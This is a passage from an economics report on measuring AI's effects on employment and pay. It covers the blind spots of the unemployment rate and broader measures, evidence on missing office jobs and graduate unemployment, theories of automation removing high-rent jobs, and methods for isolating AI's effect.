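The survey answers are hypothetical, because nobody had to give up their account, and people are often careless when no real money is involved. The $500 ceiling, by contrast, pushes the estimate down, because 12% of respondents refused even that amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out harms such as the loss of expertise. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists other harms that GDP omits, including privacy loss, greater exposure to cyberattacks and the erosion of creators' intellectual property.

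Adding the $183 billion to GDP would not give the true size of the economy, because GDP also leaves out the large value people get from electricity or coffee beyond what they pay. The surplus is better reported as a separate gain beside the wage figures. In the example economy, if 56% of the 1,000 workers used chatbots, as in Brynjolfsson's US estimate, and valued them at the American average, the benefit would be worth about $0.84 million a year. That equals nearly half of the recorded growth in GDP, but the table would not include it.

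## Reading the unemployment rate

The unemployment rate barely changes in the example economy. Before AI took over the 80 good jobs, 40 of 1,000 workers were unemployed, a rate of 4.0%. Afterwards, 40 of 988 were unemployed, a rate of 4.05%, which would still be published as 4.0%. The 68 people who moved to $40,000 jobs still counted as employed, and the 12 who left the labour force were no longer included in the calculation.

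### How the survey sorts people

The US rate comes from interviews with about 60,000 randomly chosen households a month, according to PolicyEd, a teaching site of Stanford's Hoover Institution. Interviewers don't ask people whether they are unemployed. They ask what each adult did during one particular week, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics works out the category from the answers:

1. Anyone who did any work for pay or profit that week is employed, even if it was a single hour. So is anyone with a job who was away from it because of illness, holiday, a strike or bad weather.
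2. Anyone on temporary layoff who expects to return to the same employer is unemployed, whether or not they are looking for other work.
3. Anyone else is unemployed if they were available for work and made at least one active attempt to find a job in the past four weeks.
4. Everybody left over is outside the labour force.

An attempt to find work, such as contacting an employer or going to an interview, is "active" only if it could lead to a job offer. Taking a training course does not count. A displaced clerk who retrains full time for six months without applying for jobs is therefore outside the labour force, and a government would lower the unemployment rate by paying thousands of displaced workers to do this. A graduate who accepts an offer in April, stops searching and starts work in September is also outside the labour force in July.

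The survey's sample is large, but a monthly change of less than about 0.2 percentage points could be chance. The US labour force is around 170 million, so 0.2 points is about 340,000 people. If AI put 300,000 people out of work in one month and all of them looked for new jobs, the rate might not clearly show it. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* adds that fewer households answer the survey than a decade ago, and that the monthly release is hard to use for a single occupation such as computer programming.

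### Four groups that the rate misses

The best-known omission from the unemployment rate is people who stop looking for work. Rainey reports that the US labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026. If all those people had been looking for work, the November rate would have been about 4.6%, not 4.0%. The 4.6% figure is an upper limit, because some of the fall reflects retirement and lower immigration.

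Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the November report "awesomely strong", argues that the fall in payrolls doesn't matter because most people who want a job have one, and that employers are competing for workers in a shrinking labour force. If that fully explained the fall, employers should be bidding up pay, yet hourly wages have risen more slowly than prices. Pay can take time to respond, but wage growth so far does not suggest a severe shortage of staff.

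People leaving the labour force can also distort comparisons between groups. Young graduates' unemployment rate no longer looks much better than everyone else's. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, an analysis of the household survey, concluded that this probably had less to do with a worsening market for graduates than with a long-term change in how many young people without degrees take part in the labour force. When young non-graduates stop looking for work, their unemployment rate falls, and they appear to be catching up with graduates.

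The unemployment rate also excludes people who work fewer hours than they want. A customer service agent whose employer cuts the working week from 38 hours to 15 loses about 60% of their pay but still counts as employed, because one hour of work a week is enough.

The unemployment rate also doesn't reflect the loss when people find new work at lower pay, as most of the displaced workers in the example economy do. The survey classifies people by whether they worked, so a warehouse job counts the same as the insurance job before it. Something similar has happened to young graduates in the real economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates starting in lower-paying sectors, who still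 count as employed. The loss seems to be concentrated, however, since the share of all recent graduates working in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

The last group is people whom firms never hire. Suppose the 80 well-paid workers in the example economy had retired over several years and firms had replaced them with software. Eighty younger people who would have got those jobs take $40,000 jobs instead. Nobody has lost a job or claimed unemployment insurance, and the unemployment rate is still 4.0%, but the number of good jobs has fallen from 100 to 20, as before.

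### Broader measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a wider rate, known as U-6, which takes in some of the people in these groups:

U-6 = (unemployed + marginally attached + part-time for economic reasons) ÷ (labour force + marginally attached) × 100

Marginally attached people want a job, are available and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. People working part-time for economic reasons want full-time work but can't get it or have had their hours cut. If the 12 people who left the labour force in the example economy are all marginally attached, U-6 rises from 4.0% to 52 ÷ 1,000, or 5.2%. If 30 of the 68 who found new jobs could also get only part-time hours, it would reach 8.2%. But once the 12 have gone a year without searching, U-6 excludes them too.

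Participation among people of prime working age (25 to 54) falls when people without work stop looking for it. Unlike U-6, it does not recover once they have gone a year without looking. The age limits matter because overall participation falls as the population ages. If the example economy has another 200 prime-age adults who were never in the labour force, participation falls from 1,000 of 1,200 (83.3%) to 988 of 1,200 (82.3%) and stays down for as long as the 12 stay out. In the United States this rate was about 83.5% in 2025, near its highest in two decades, so there was no sign by then of prime-age workers giving up in large numbers. The rate leaves out people aged 22 to 24, who are among the most likely to suffer if firms stop hiring juniors.

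The employment-population ratio is the share of all adults who have jobs, so it falls when people lose jobs, whether or not they keep looking for work. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official data, gives a ratio of 59.3% for November. Because the ratio includes retired people, it is best to look at it for a fixed age group as well.

The hires rate is the number of people employers take on in a month as a percentage of total employment. It can fall well before unemployment rises, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. The rate was about 3.3% in 2025, much the same as in 2013, when unemployment averaged more than 7%. It also falls when fewer people quit, because employers have fewer posts to refill. Equitable Growth notes that the official survey behind the rate covers roughly 16,000 workplaces and has no breakdown by occupation, so it can't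 show which workers firms have stopped hiring, such as claims adjusters or cleaners. In the example economy, the hires rate would rise for a time because 68 displaced people start new jobs.

Weekly claims for unemployment insurance are the quickest official signal of layoffs, but contractors and people without recent work usually cannot file them. In some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits.

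The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, founded by the former US bank regulator Gene Ludwig, tries to capture low pay directly in its "true rate of unemployment". It counts people as employed only if they earn at least $20,000 a year in 2020 dollars and either work full time or work part time and don't want longer hours. In a Politico article in February 2025, Ludwig put this rate at 23.7%, when the official rate was about 4%.

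Critics object that this is a measure of low pay with a misleading name, since many of the "unemployed" work full time. A student who earns $10,000 from a weekend job and wants no more hours also counts as unemployed. The series has tended to rise and fall with the official rate, and it was higher in the 1990s, so a reading of 24% does not show that workers are worse off than they used to be. These objections seem right when people quote the figure as a rate of joblessness. It is a reasonable count of people who lack adequate work, provided that its users compare it with its own past.

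The institute's earnings threshold is a bigger problem for measuring the loss of good jobs, because a person whose pay falls from $70,000 to $40,000 is still well above it. The table shows how the measures respond in the example economy, assuming that everyone with a job works full time and that the 12 leavers looked for work within the past year.

| Measure | Before | After | Who moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
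| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.0% | Nobody |
| U-6 | 4.0% | 5.2% | The 12 leavers, for up to a year |
| Prime-age participation | 83.3% | 82.3% | The 12 leavers |
| Ludwig Institute's "true rate" | 4.0% | 4.0% | Nobody |

None of them reflects the $30,000 a year that each of the 68 people lost, which adds up to $2.04 million of the $2.88 million in lost wages.

### The missing office jobs

Researchers who suspect that firms have stopped hiring usually estimate the number of missing jobs by extending an old trend and comparing it with actual employment. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job postings and careers, and the nonprofit RAISE US, does this for American office work. If white-collar employment had kept to its 2005–19 path, it would now be about 33.4 million rather than 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, according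 to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report attributes the gap to workers who "aren't being laid off" but are "not being hired in the first place".

The size of the gap depends on which past trend is used for comparison. The estimate of 2.3 million missing office jobs assumes that hiring would have continued at its 2010s pace, when the economy was recovering. Using the 2005–19 trend, which includes the 2008 financial crisis, gives a gap about a third smaller, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same industries. Employment may also be unable to follow either trend now that the labour force is shrinking. But a general shortage of workers can't fully explain the gap, because the rest of the economy has kept adding jobs since white-collar employment peaked.

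The report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the wider economy it hardly changed. That is a modest fall. If entry-level jobs had averaged 30% of postings, the share would now be between 27.6% and 29.1%. The contrast with the wider economy makes the evidence more convincing, but the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when firms may have advertised unusually many junior jobs. Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Equitable Growth cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were for positions companies never intended to fill.

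The researchers warn that AI may not account for all the missing jobs, since higher interest rates and employers cutting back after over-hiring in the pandemic may have contributed. Their funding is also relevant. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation are helping to pay for RAISE US, which aims to prepare workers for an economy changed by AI. AI companies have no obvious interest in exaggerating how many jobs their products destroy, but an organisation set up to deal with disruption has some reason to look for it.

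A missing job doesn't necessarily leave someone unemployed. If all 1.5 million people were unemployed, they would make up more than a fifth of the 6.9 million Americans now out of work. Most of them are probably working elsewhere. The shortfall doesn't measure how much they earn or how many have no degree.

### New graduates in the summer of 2026

If firms had cut junior hiring sharply, some of the people they turned away should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for them in the household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were not enrolled in school, focusing on June, July and August, when most graduates enter the job market. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to visibly affect this group.

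Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so rates from different months aren't directly comparable. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, gives a rate of 5.6% for new graduates in early 2026. Fairlie and Wu found 7.3% for the summer, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Most of the difference between the two figures is seasonal. The 7.3% rate was above the 6.3% of summer 2022 and below the 7.8% of summer 2024.

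Fairlie and Wu then addressed the objection that graduates might have given up searching. They added everyone who was outside the labour force but said they wanted a job, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". This measure is broader than U-6, which requires a search within the past year. Including this group raised the graduates' rate by nearly two points, but it did so in earlier years too, and the rise in 2026 was still not statistically significant.

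They also compared graduates with two other groups, college graduates aged 30 to 49 and people of the same age without a degree:

estimated effect = (change in graduates' rate) − (change in comparison group's rate)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects both groups, such as a slowdown across the economy. Neither comparison showed a significant increase for recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. That could have little to do with AI, since firms may find juniors harder to train remotely, but jobs done entirely on a computer are also the easiest for AI to take over.

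This is good evidence against a wave of graduate unemployment, and the wider definition answers one of the main complaints about the official rate. It is weaker evidence that AI has done no harm. The sample of recent graduates is small, so a moderate increase in their unemployment might not be statistically significant. If AI raised unemployment by one point among both graduates and young people without degrees, comparing the two groups would show no effect. A graduate who fails to get an analyst's job and takes one in a café is employed under both definitions. This could reconcile the result with payroll studies that find fewer young people in exposed occupations, because employment in an occupation can fall without raising unemployment if those who miss out find work elsewhere.

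### How late, and how low?

Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the unemployment rate a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people AI affects. The rate lags because firms usually stop hiring before they lay off staff. It is a lower bound because many of those affected leave the labour force, never enter it or end up underemployed. *Brief #14* suggests that hiring and labour force participation might be better measures of disruption.

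The argument holds only for the part of unemployment that AI causes. Most of the 6.9 million unemployed people are out of work for other reasons, so total unemployment could easily exceed the number of people AI has harmed. AI can also push unemployment down, as Furman's estimate for the data-centre boom shows, and a stable rate may hide both new construction jobs and lost office jobs. Hiring and participation figures also don't separate AI's effects from other causes. They are better early warnings, but they would have moved only briefly, if at all, when the 68 workers in the example economy changed jobs.

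Low unemployment is still valuable. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues in an essay described by Irwin and Brown that governments should put full employment ahead of cash compensation for lost jobs, because workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions. A clerk displaced at 4% unemployment will probably find a better replacement job than one displaced at 8%. But the rate is much less useful for deciding when to help that clerk. Anthropic's proposed framework would expand unemployment insurance when the rate reached about 10%, which would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people than now.

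## Checking whether automation falls on well-paid jobs

The claims clerk who swapped a good job for a worse one is an invented example, not evidence that automation tends to remove good jobs. If firms automated well-paid and badly paid work equally often, most displaced workers would end up in jobs much like the ones they lost, and the unemployment rate would hide very little. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms have a reason to automate better-paid jobs first, and they find that US firms did so between 1980 and 2016. The argument matters for AI because employers face the same choice about which jobs to automate, whether they use welding robots or chatbots.

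### Why firms automate jobs that pay rents

Suppose an employer pays a worker $33.75 an hour, and the worker could earn $25 elsewhere. The $8.75 difference is worker rent. It may exist because a union negotiated it, a licence limits entry to the occupation, or the firm pays extra to keep staff motivated. Suppose a machine can do the same work for $30 an hour.

The employer compares the machine's cost of $30 an hour with the worker's wage of $33.75, buys the machine and saves $3.75 an hour. For the economy as a whole, the right comparison is with $25, the value of the worker's time in the next job. The country spends $30 on a machine to free up $25 worth of labour, so it loses $5 an hour. This equals the worker's loss of $8.75 minus the firm's gain of $3.75.

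The result depends on the price of the machine:

| Machine's cost per hour | Firm's saving | Worker's loss | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | None (the firm keeps the worker) | None | None |
| $30 | $3.75 | $8.75 | −$5 |
| $20 | $13.75 | $8.75 | +$5 |
| $5 | $28.75 | $8.75 | +$20 |

Whenever the firm buys the machine, its saving overstates the economy's gain by the amount of the rent. A colleague with the same skills who earns only $25 would keep their job in the $30 case, because the machine would cost more than their wage. Automation therefore tends to remove the better-paid jobs among workers with similar skills. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that this holds even if inventors are no more likely to invent machines for high-rent tasks than for low-rent ones.

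They write the condition for wasteful automation as an inequality. Without the subscripts that label the worker's group, it is:

(w × μₓ) ÷ ψ > 1 ÷ (q × ψₖ) > (w × μ) ÷ ψ

Here w is the group's basic wage, μₓ is the multiple of it that task x pays, and μ is the average multiple across the tasks the group still does. ψ is how much a worker produces in an hour. The middle term is the machine's cost for the same output, where 1 ÷ q is the price of a unit of equipment and ψₖ is how much that unit produces. Automation is wasteful when the machine costs less than the wage for the task but more than the worker could earn elsewhere. In the example above, the wage is $33.75, the machine costs $30, and the worker could earn $25 elsewhere.

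Rents also cause waste before automation, because high-rent jobs are expensive to fill, so firms create fewer of them than would be best for the economy. Automation then removes some of those jobs.

### The evidence for 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated what share of each group's tasks firms had automated. To do this, they combined the spread of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery across 49 industries with each group's share of the routine work in those industries. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay range lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. For every 10% of its tasks that a group lost, its average pay fell by about 20% relative to other groups.

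The strongest evidence is the pattern of losses within each group. Between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group's pay, wages fell by about 16% for every 10 percentage points of tasks lost. Between the 70th and 90th, they fell by 25% to 30%. The largest losses extend up to about the 95th percentile, but at the 99th the fall is about as small as at the bottom. The theory predicts this U shape. The lowest-paid members of a group earn no rent, so they lose only because demand for people like them weakens. Better-paid members can also lose a rent, while a few at the very top have jobs that machines can't yet do.

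These percentiles rank pay within a group. A woman at the 80th percentile among high-school graduates of her age may earn less than a typical woman with a degree. But she is well paid for her qualifications, which is close to this report's definition of a good job.

The U shape gives one estimate of the rents that workers lost. In the version with the fullest controls, losing a tenth of its tasks cut a group's basic pay by 15.3% and its average pay by a further 3.7%. For the loss of a tenth of the work to cause that further 3.7% fall, the lost jobs must have paid about 37% more than the alternatives. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this estimate by identifying high-rent jobs in four other ways and measuring how far automation had moved workers out of them.

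| Evidence used to identify rents | Rent in the jobs lost | After adjusting for job quality |
|---|---|---|
| Larger wage falls higher up within each group | 37% | 28% |
| Pay gaps between industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% | 37% |
| Pay cuts that workers took after losing a job | 20% | 19% |
| How often workers leave for another job | 28% | – |
| How often workers quit into unemployment | 45% | – |

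Their central estimate is 35%, the same rent as in the $33.75 example. The clerk is a severe case, since $62,000 is 55% more than $40,000. The 68 people who changed jobs in the example economy lost even more, since they used to earn 75% more than they do now. With a rent of 35%, they would have earned $54,000 before and each lost $14,000 a year instead of $30,000.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the effects of automation over the period, with and without the loss of rents.

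| Effect of automation, 1980–2016 | If no rents were lost | With rents of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay of men without a degree | −2.4% | −8.0% |
| Real pay of women without a degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Average real pay | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| Total factor productivity | +3.0% | +0.3% |
| Share of the rise in inequality between groups | 42% | 52% |

The 52% figure covers only inequality between groups. Within the groups that automation hit hardest, pay became more equal because the better-paid jobs disappeared. A measure of inequality across all workers would combine the two effects.

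Lost rents offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gain, and a simple calculation gives similar figures. For example, an employer might pay workers $135 when they could earn $100 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines cut the cost of a task by 30%, so the firm saves $40.50. The workers lose their $35 rent, which offsets 86% of the saving and leaves a gain of $5.50. With a rent of 20%, the offset is 56%. With a rent of 50%, the loss is larger than the saving, and productivity also falls in the full model. The assumed 30% comes from research on industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every machine and program. If the true saving were 50%, a rent of 35% would offset only about half of it.

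In the model, automation raised GDP by 14.4% over the period but consumption by less than 0.5%, because most of the extra output went into making the equipment. A government that quoted GDP would therefore have overstated the benefit to households about 30-fold. Acemoglu makes the same point about firms in *Study*, an MIT News article (Dizikes, 2026): "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

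### Are the wage gaps really rents?

Extra pay is not a rent when a job pays more than its alternatives because it is dangerous or dull, or because the person doing it is unusually good. Automating a dangerous job is often an improvement, even though the worker's pay falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for working conditions with a 1977 survey that asked workers about hours, comfort, security and whether their jobs felt worthwhile. The adjustment lowered the first estimate from 37% to 28% and barely changed the others. It is crude, because the survey predates the period studied and they averaged the answers across whole industries.

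Comparing the same person's pay before and after a layoff accounts better for differences in ability, and it gives the lowest figure, 20%. Even that may be too high. A clerk who spent ten years learning one insurer's systems loses the value of that knowledge on leaving, and this loss would be counted as a lost rent. Low quit rates also suggest that a job pays a rent, since people seldom leave jobs that pay them more than they could get elsewhere. But to convert quit rates into a percentage of pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the same pay gaps between industries and occupations that they were trying to check, so these estimates aren't independent support. A cautious analyst would use 20% and treat 35% as plausible.

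The loss of middle-paid jobs doesn't prove that firms were targeting rents, either. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) shows that firms may automate moderately difficult work rather than the easiest work simply because low-paid workers do the easiest work for less than machines would cost. A minimum wage makes this less likely in the model.

How automation affects pay depends heavily on whether these rents exist. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, assume a competitive economy, in which no worker earns a rent, and prove that automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. They estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, and that its fall produced 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. If they are right, the record-low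 US labour share could be good for average pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that automation would have raised average pay by 4.5% if workers had lost no rents. But the evidence that laid-off workers take pay cuts makes the competitive assumption hard to accept in full, and average pay is a poor guide to what happened to people who lost a particular job.

### Why doesn't the worker take a pay cut?

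The worker earning $33.75 could offer to stay for $29. The employer would pay $1 less than the machine costs, the worker would still earn $4 more than elsewhere, and the employer wouldn't buy the wasteful machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that workers and firms don't make such deals, and treat rents as fixed. They acknowledge that the waste would disappear if workers and firms always struck the best available bargain.

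Firms often find it hard to cut one worker's pay, because a union contract or licensing rule sets it or because they need the higher wage to keep people working hard. The theory requires only that pay doesn't adjust fully. The data offer some support, since the estimates based on workers moving out of high-rent jobs are roughly as large as the one based on pay. If firms had mostly cut wages and kept their staff, the estimates based on moves would be much smaller. But the estimates range from about 20% to 45%, so firms may still have cut wages a fair amount.

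A pay cut would also be harder to detect than a lost job. At $29 an hour, the worker earns $4.75 less but keeps the same title at the same firm, so even a count of displaced workers would not show the loss.

### Robots, office software and AI

The machines in the study mostly took over routine work, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms automated nothing else. But exposure to AI is higher in better-paid jobs. According to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune (2026), median pay is $97,000 in the occupations most exposed to AI and $46,000 in the least exposed. Nearly 70% of workers in the most exposed jobs have a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10% in the least exposed. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, also find that exposure is highest in well-paid jobs held by highly educated workers.

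High pay doesn't always mean a high rent, though. If AI removed the job of the software developer in the earlier example while rival firms kept hiring, the developer would lose only about $2,000 a year. If AI removed such jobs everywhere, the developer's alternatives would get worse too, and most of the loss would come from weaker demand for developers. The 42% in the table of effects comes from the same kind of weaker demand.

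The theory may still apply to graduates, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar rates of rent loss among workers with and without degrees, although non-graduates had lost far more tasks. They also found some signs that rent loss had weakened over time, which fits the idea that firms automate the highest-rent jobs first. Fewer rents may therefore remain for AI to remove in factories and back offices than in professions that earlier machines did not affect.

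Licences complicate this, because a licence that creates a rent can also protect the job from automation. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI in white-collar work, notes that the law requires firms to use licensed tax advisers for many filings, so AI is unlikely to replace the advisers directly. The employers in the study expected to gain financially from automation but not to share the gains proportionally with staff.

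So far, studies of AI have mostly compared pay between occupations:

- A paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) found that wage growth after 2022 slowed more in exposed occupations. By 2026, pay was roughly 8% lower in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one, other things equal. This accounts for about 28% of the fall in graduates' pay advantage since 2022, though the authors don't claim that AI caused it.
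- Economists at the investment firm Apollo found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). The slowdown was sharpest in lower-paying occupations.
- *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that AI squeezed pay at the top and helped workers with little education.
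- Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that two years after ChatGPT's launch, AI had changed how people worked but not what they earned.

Apollo's result does not necessarily contradict the idea that automation falls on well-paid jobs, because workers in a low-paid occupation can still earn a large rent if their alternatives are poor. None of these comparisons settles the matter, because rents show up in pay differences between similar people. A test equivalent to Acemoglu and Restrepo's would take a group such as women in their thirties with a bachelor's degree and check whether, among those whose work AI can do, pay fell further at the 80th percentile than at the 30th.

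*Who Delegates to AI* (2026), a study of how people set up AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, found more adoption in better-paid occupations. The link weakened once the researchers allowed for whether AI could do the work, and it reversed among occupations that require a master's degree or more. This is only weak support for the theory, because setting up an agent doesn't mean that a firm has replaced anyone.

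The price of AI affects the argument more than the type of worker does. AI prices are falling so fast that a system costing $30 an hour today may soon cost $5 or less. At $5, the economy gains $20 for every hour of work the system replaces, so the automation isn't wasteful, though the worker still loses $8.75 an hour. Falling prices therefore make it less likely that AI is holding back productivity, but they don't reduce the harm to people who lose high-rent jobs.

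### The case that bargaining power matters more

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer offer a different explanation of slow wage growth in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024). They blame the decline of unions, the erosion of the federal minimum wage and other policy choices that strengthened employers. They say technology has played little part and that politicians and commentators too often invoke it as a distraction. In their view, the best policy on AI is to improve workers' bargaining position.

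The two explanations describe different events, which could both have happened in the same decades. Suppose a union loses members and can no longer defend the $33.75 wage, which falls to $28. The $30 machine now costs more than the worker, who keeps the job but loses $5.75 an hour without any automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's four checks would miss this loss because they hold each job's rent fixed and count only workers' moves between jobs.

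The effects of automation and weaker unions are hard to separate in the wage data. American car-making, for example, brought in robots while its unions were shrinking. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main controls cover sex, education and shifts between industries, including manufacturing, but not union membership, so some of the damage they attribute to automation may be due to weaker unions. Even so, their 52% estimate would have to be far too high for technology to have had little to do with the rise in inequality between groups. The estimate leaves almost half of that rise for other causes.

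Stronger bargaining could also lead firms to replace workers if it covers only wages. If a union raises pay from $28 to $33.75, the $30 machine becomes worth buying. Research that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite found that labour market reforms that raised wages led firms to automate more. A union that negotiates over when and how the firm brings in AI, as well as over pay, could protect both the wage and the job, at least until AI becomes so cheap that the firm would rather pay compensation than keep the worker. Automation can also weaken unions, because an employer who can buy the machine can credibly threaten to replace workers.

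### Can firms automate too much for their own good?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that, apart from rents, firms may automate too much because displaced workers are also customers. Suppose an industry has seven identical firms, and a task costs $100 a day in wages or $30 with AI. Suppose also that a displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay, and that workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Automating one task saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. The seven firms share the lost sales equally, so the firm that automates bears only $5 of them. Its net gain is $65, while the seven firms together gain only $35.

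Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms stop at some point, but they go well past the level that would give them the highest total profit. The excess share of tasks that they automate is:

excess automation = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k

Here ℓ is the sales the industry loses per task ($35), N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and would not over-automate. With very many competitors, firms would automate twice as much as their owners would collectively choose. No firm gains by holding back, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales. In the model, a universal basic income raises everyone's spending but leaves the $65 incentive unchanged, while a tax of $30 on each automated task removes the excess automation.

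The conclusion depends heavily on what happens to the displaced workers. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the industry's sales would rise and firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and the gap narrows if they do. The model covers one industry and one period, and the paper describes it as identifying a weakness in the economy, not diagnosing a crisis. The paper suggests looking for profits that fall while layoffs mount. There is little sign of that in the United States in late 2026, where GDP is growing and labour's share of output is at a record low.

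This kind of trap would be easier to spot than the loss of rents because falling sales would drag down GDP, though it may be harder to see if the damage is local. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model a region whose law firms, accountants and designers can either keep teams of specialists or hand much of the work to AI that they pay for by use. Salaries are mostly spent nearby, while AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere. Local spending is high enough to support every team if most firms keep theirs, but if most automate, it shrinks and a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money. Every firm earns more when most keep their teams, but either situation can last. Banerjee and Wang conclude that a temporary payment from automated firms to those that keep their teams could restore the better outcome, which would then last without it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax,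 by contrast, has to stay in place for as long as displaced workers fail to recover their pay.

Neither theory settles whether automation raises or lowers total spending. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, gets either result from the same model by changing how productive the machines are, who owns them and whether displaced workers can retrain. A rough comparison with current data puts the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. National GDP would be a poor guide to a slump like the one Banerjee and Wang describe, because it would include the AI supplier's revenue along with the region's losses. An analyst would need the region's own pay and employment figures.

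## Separating AI's effect from other causes

An analyst who finds that an industry has lost good jobs still has to show that AI caused the loss. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced the number of office jobs without AI. Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, so economists compare jobs or firms that AI affects a lot with others that it affects little.

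### Comparing changes instead of levels

In Denmark, people who use AI chatbots with their employer's encouragement earn about 9% more than similar people who don't use them, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard found this by tracing the same people's earnings through official records. Better-paid people were more likely to take up chatbots. Researchers therefore measure how much each group's pay or employment changed and subtract one change from the other, as Fairlie and Wu did with graduates.

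The subtraction gives AI's effect only if employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, which is doubtful when one group is mostly office workers and the other is cooks and builders. Workers moving between the groups also distort the comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 claims clerks and 1,000 warehouse workers, AI removes 100 of the clerks' jobs, and all 100 clerks go to work in warehouses. Claims employment falls by 10% and warehouse employment rises by 10%, so the gap is 20 percentage points, twice the true loss. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, warn that such moves can enlarge the measured decline.

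### Which jobs count as exposed

Many studies use Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of the tasks that make up each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise. The ratings reflect what models could do in early 2023, whether or not anyone uses them for those tasks.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measure "observed exposure" instead. They count a task only if AI could speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, tasks where it assists a person get half, and each task also counts in proportion to the time it takes. If a clerk spends 40% of the week on letters that Claude writes alone, 30% on assessments that it helps with and 30% on phone calls made without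 it, the clerk's exposure is 40% + 15% + 0% = 55%.

On this measure, computer programmers have an exposure of 75% and data entry keyers 67%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have none. Across computing and mathematical occupations, Claude covers 33% of tasks, although AI could speed up 94% according to the older ratings. Observed exposure is closer to what happens in workplaces, but it depends on one company's customers, so an occupation that relied entirely on a rival's chatbot would appear unexposed.

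### The gap among young American workers

In the best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and follow employment in each age group from November 2022.

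Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, there would have been 110 of them for every 100 at the start, but there were 89:

1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%.

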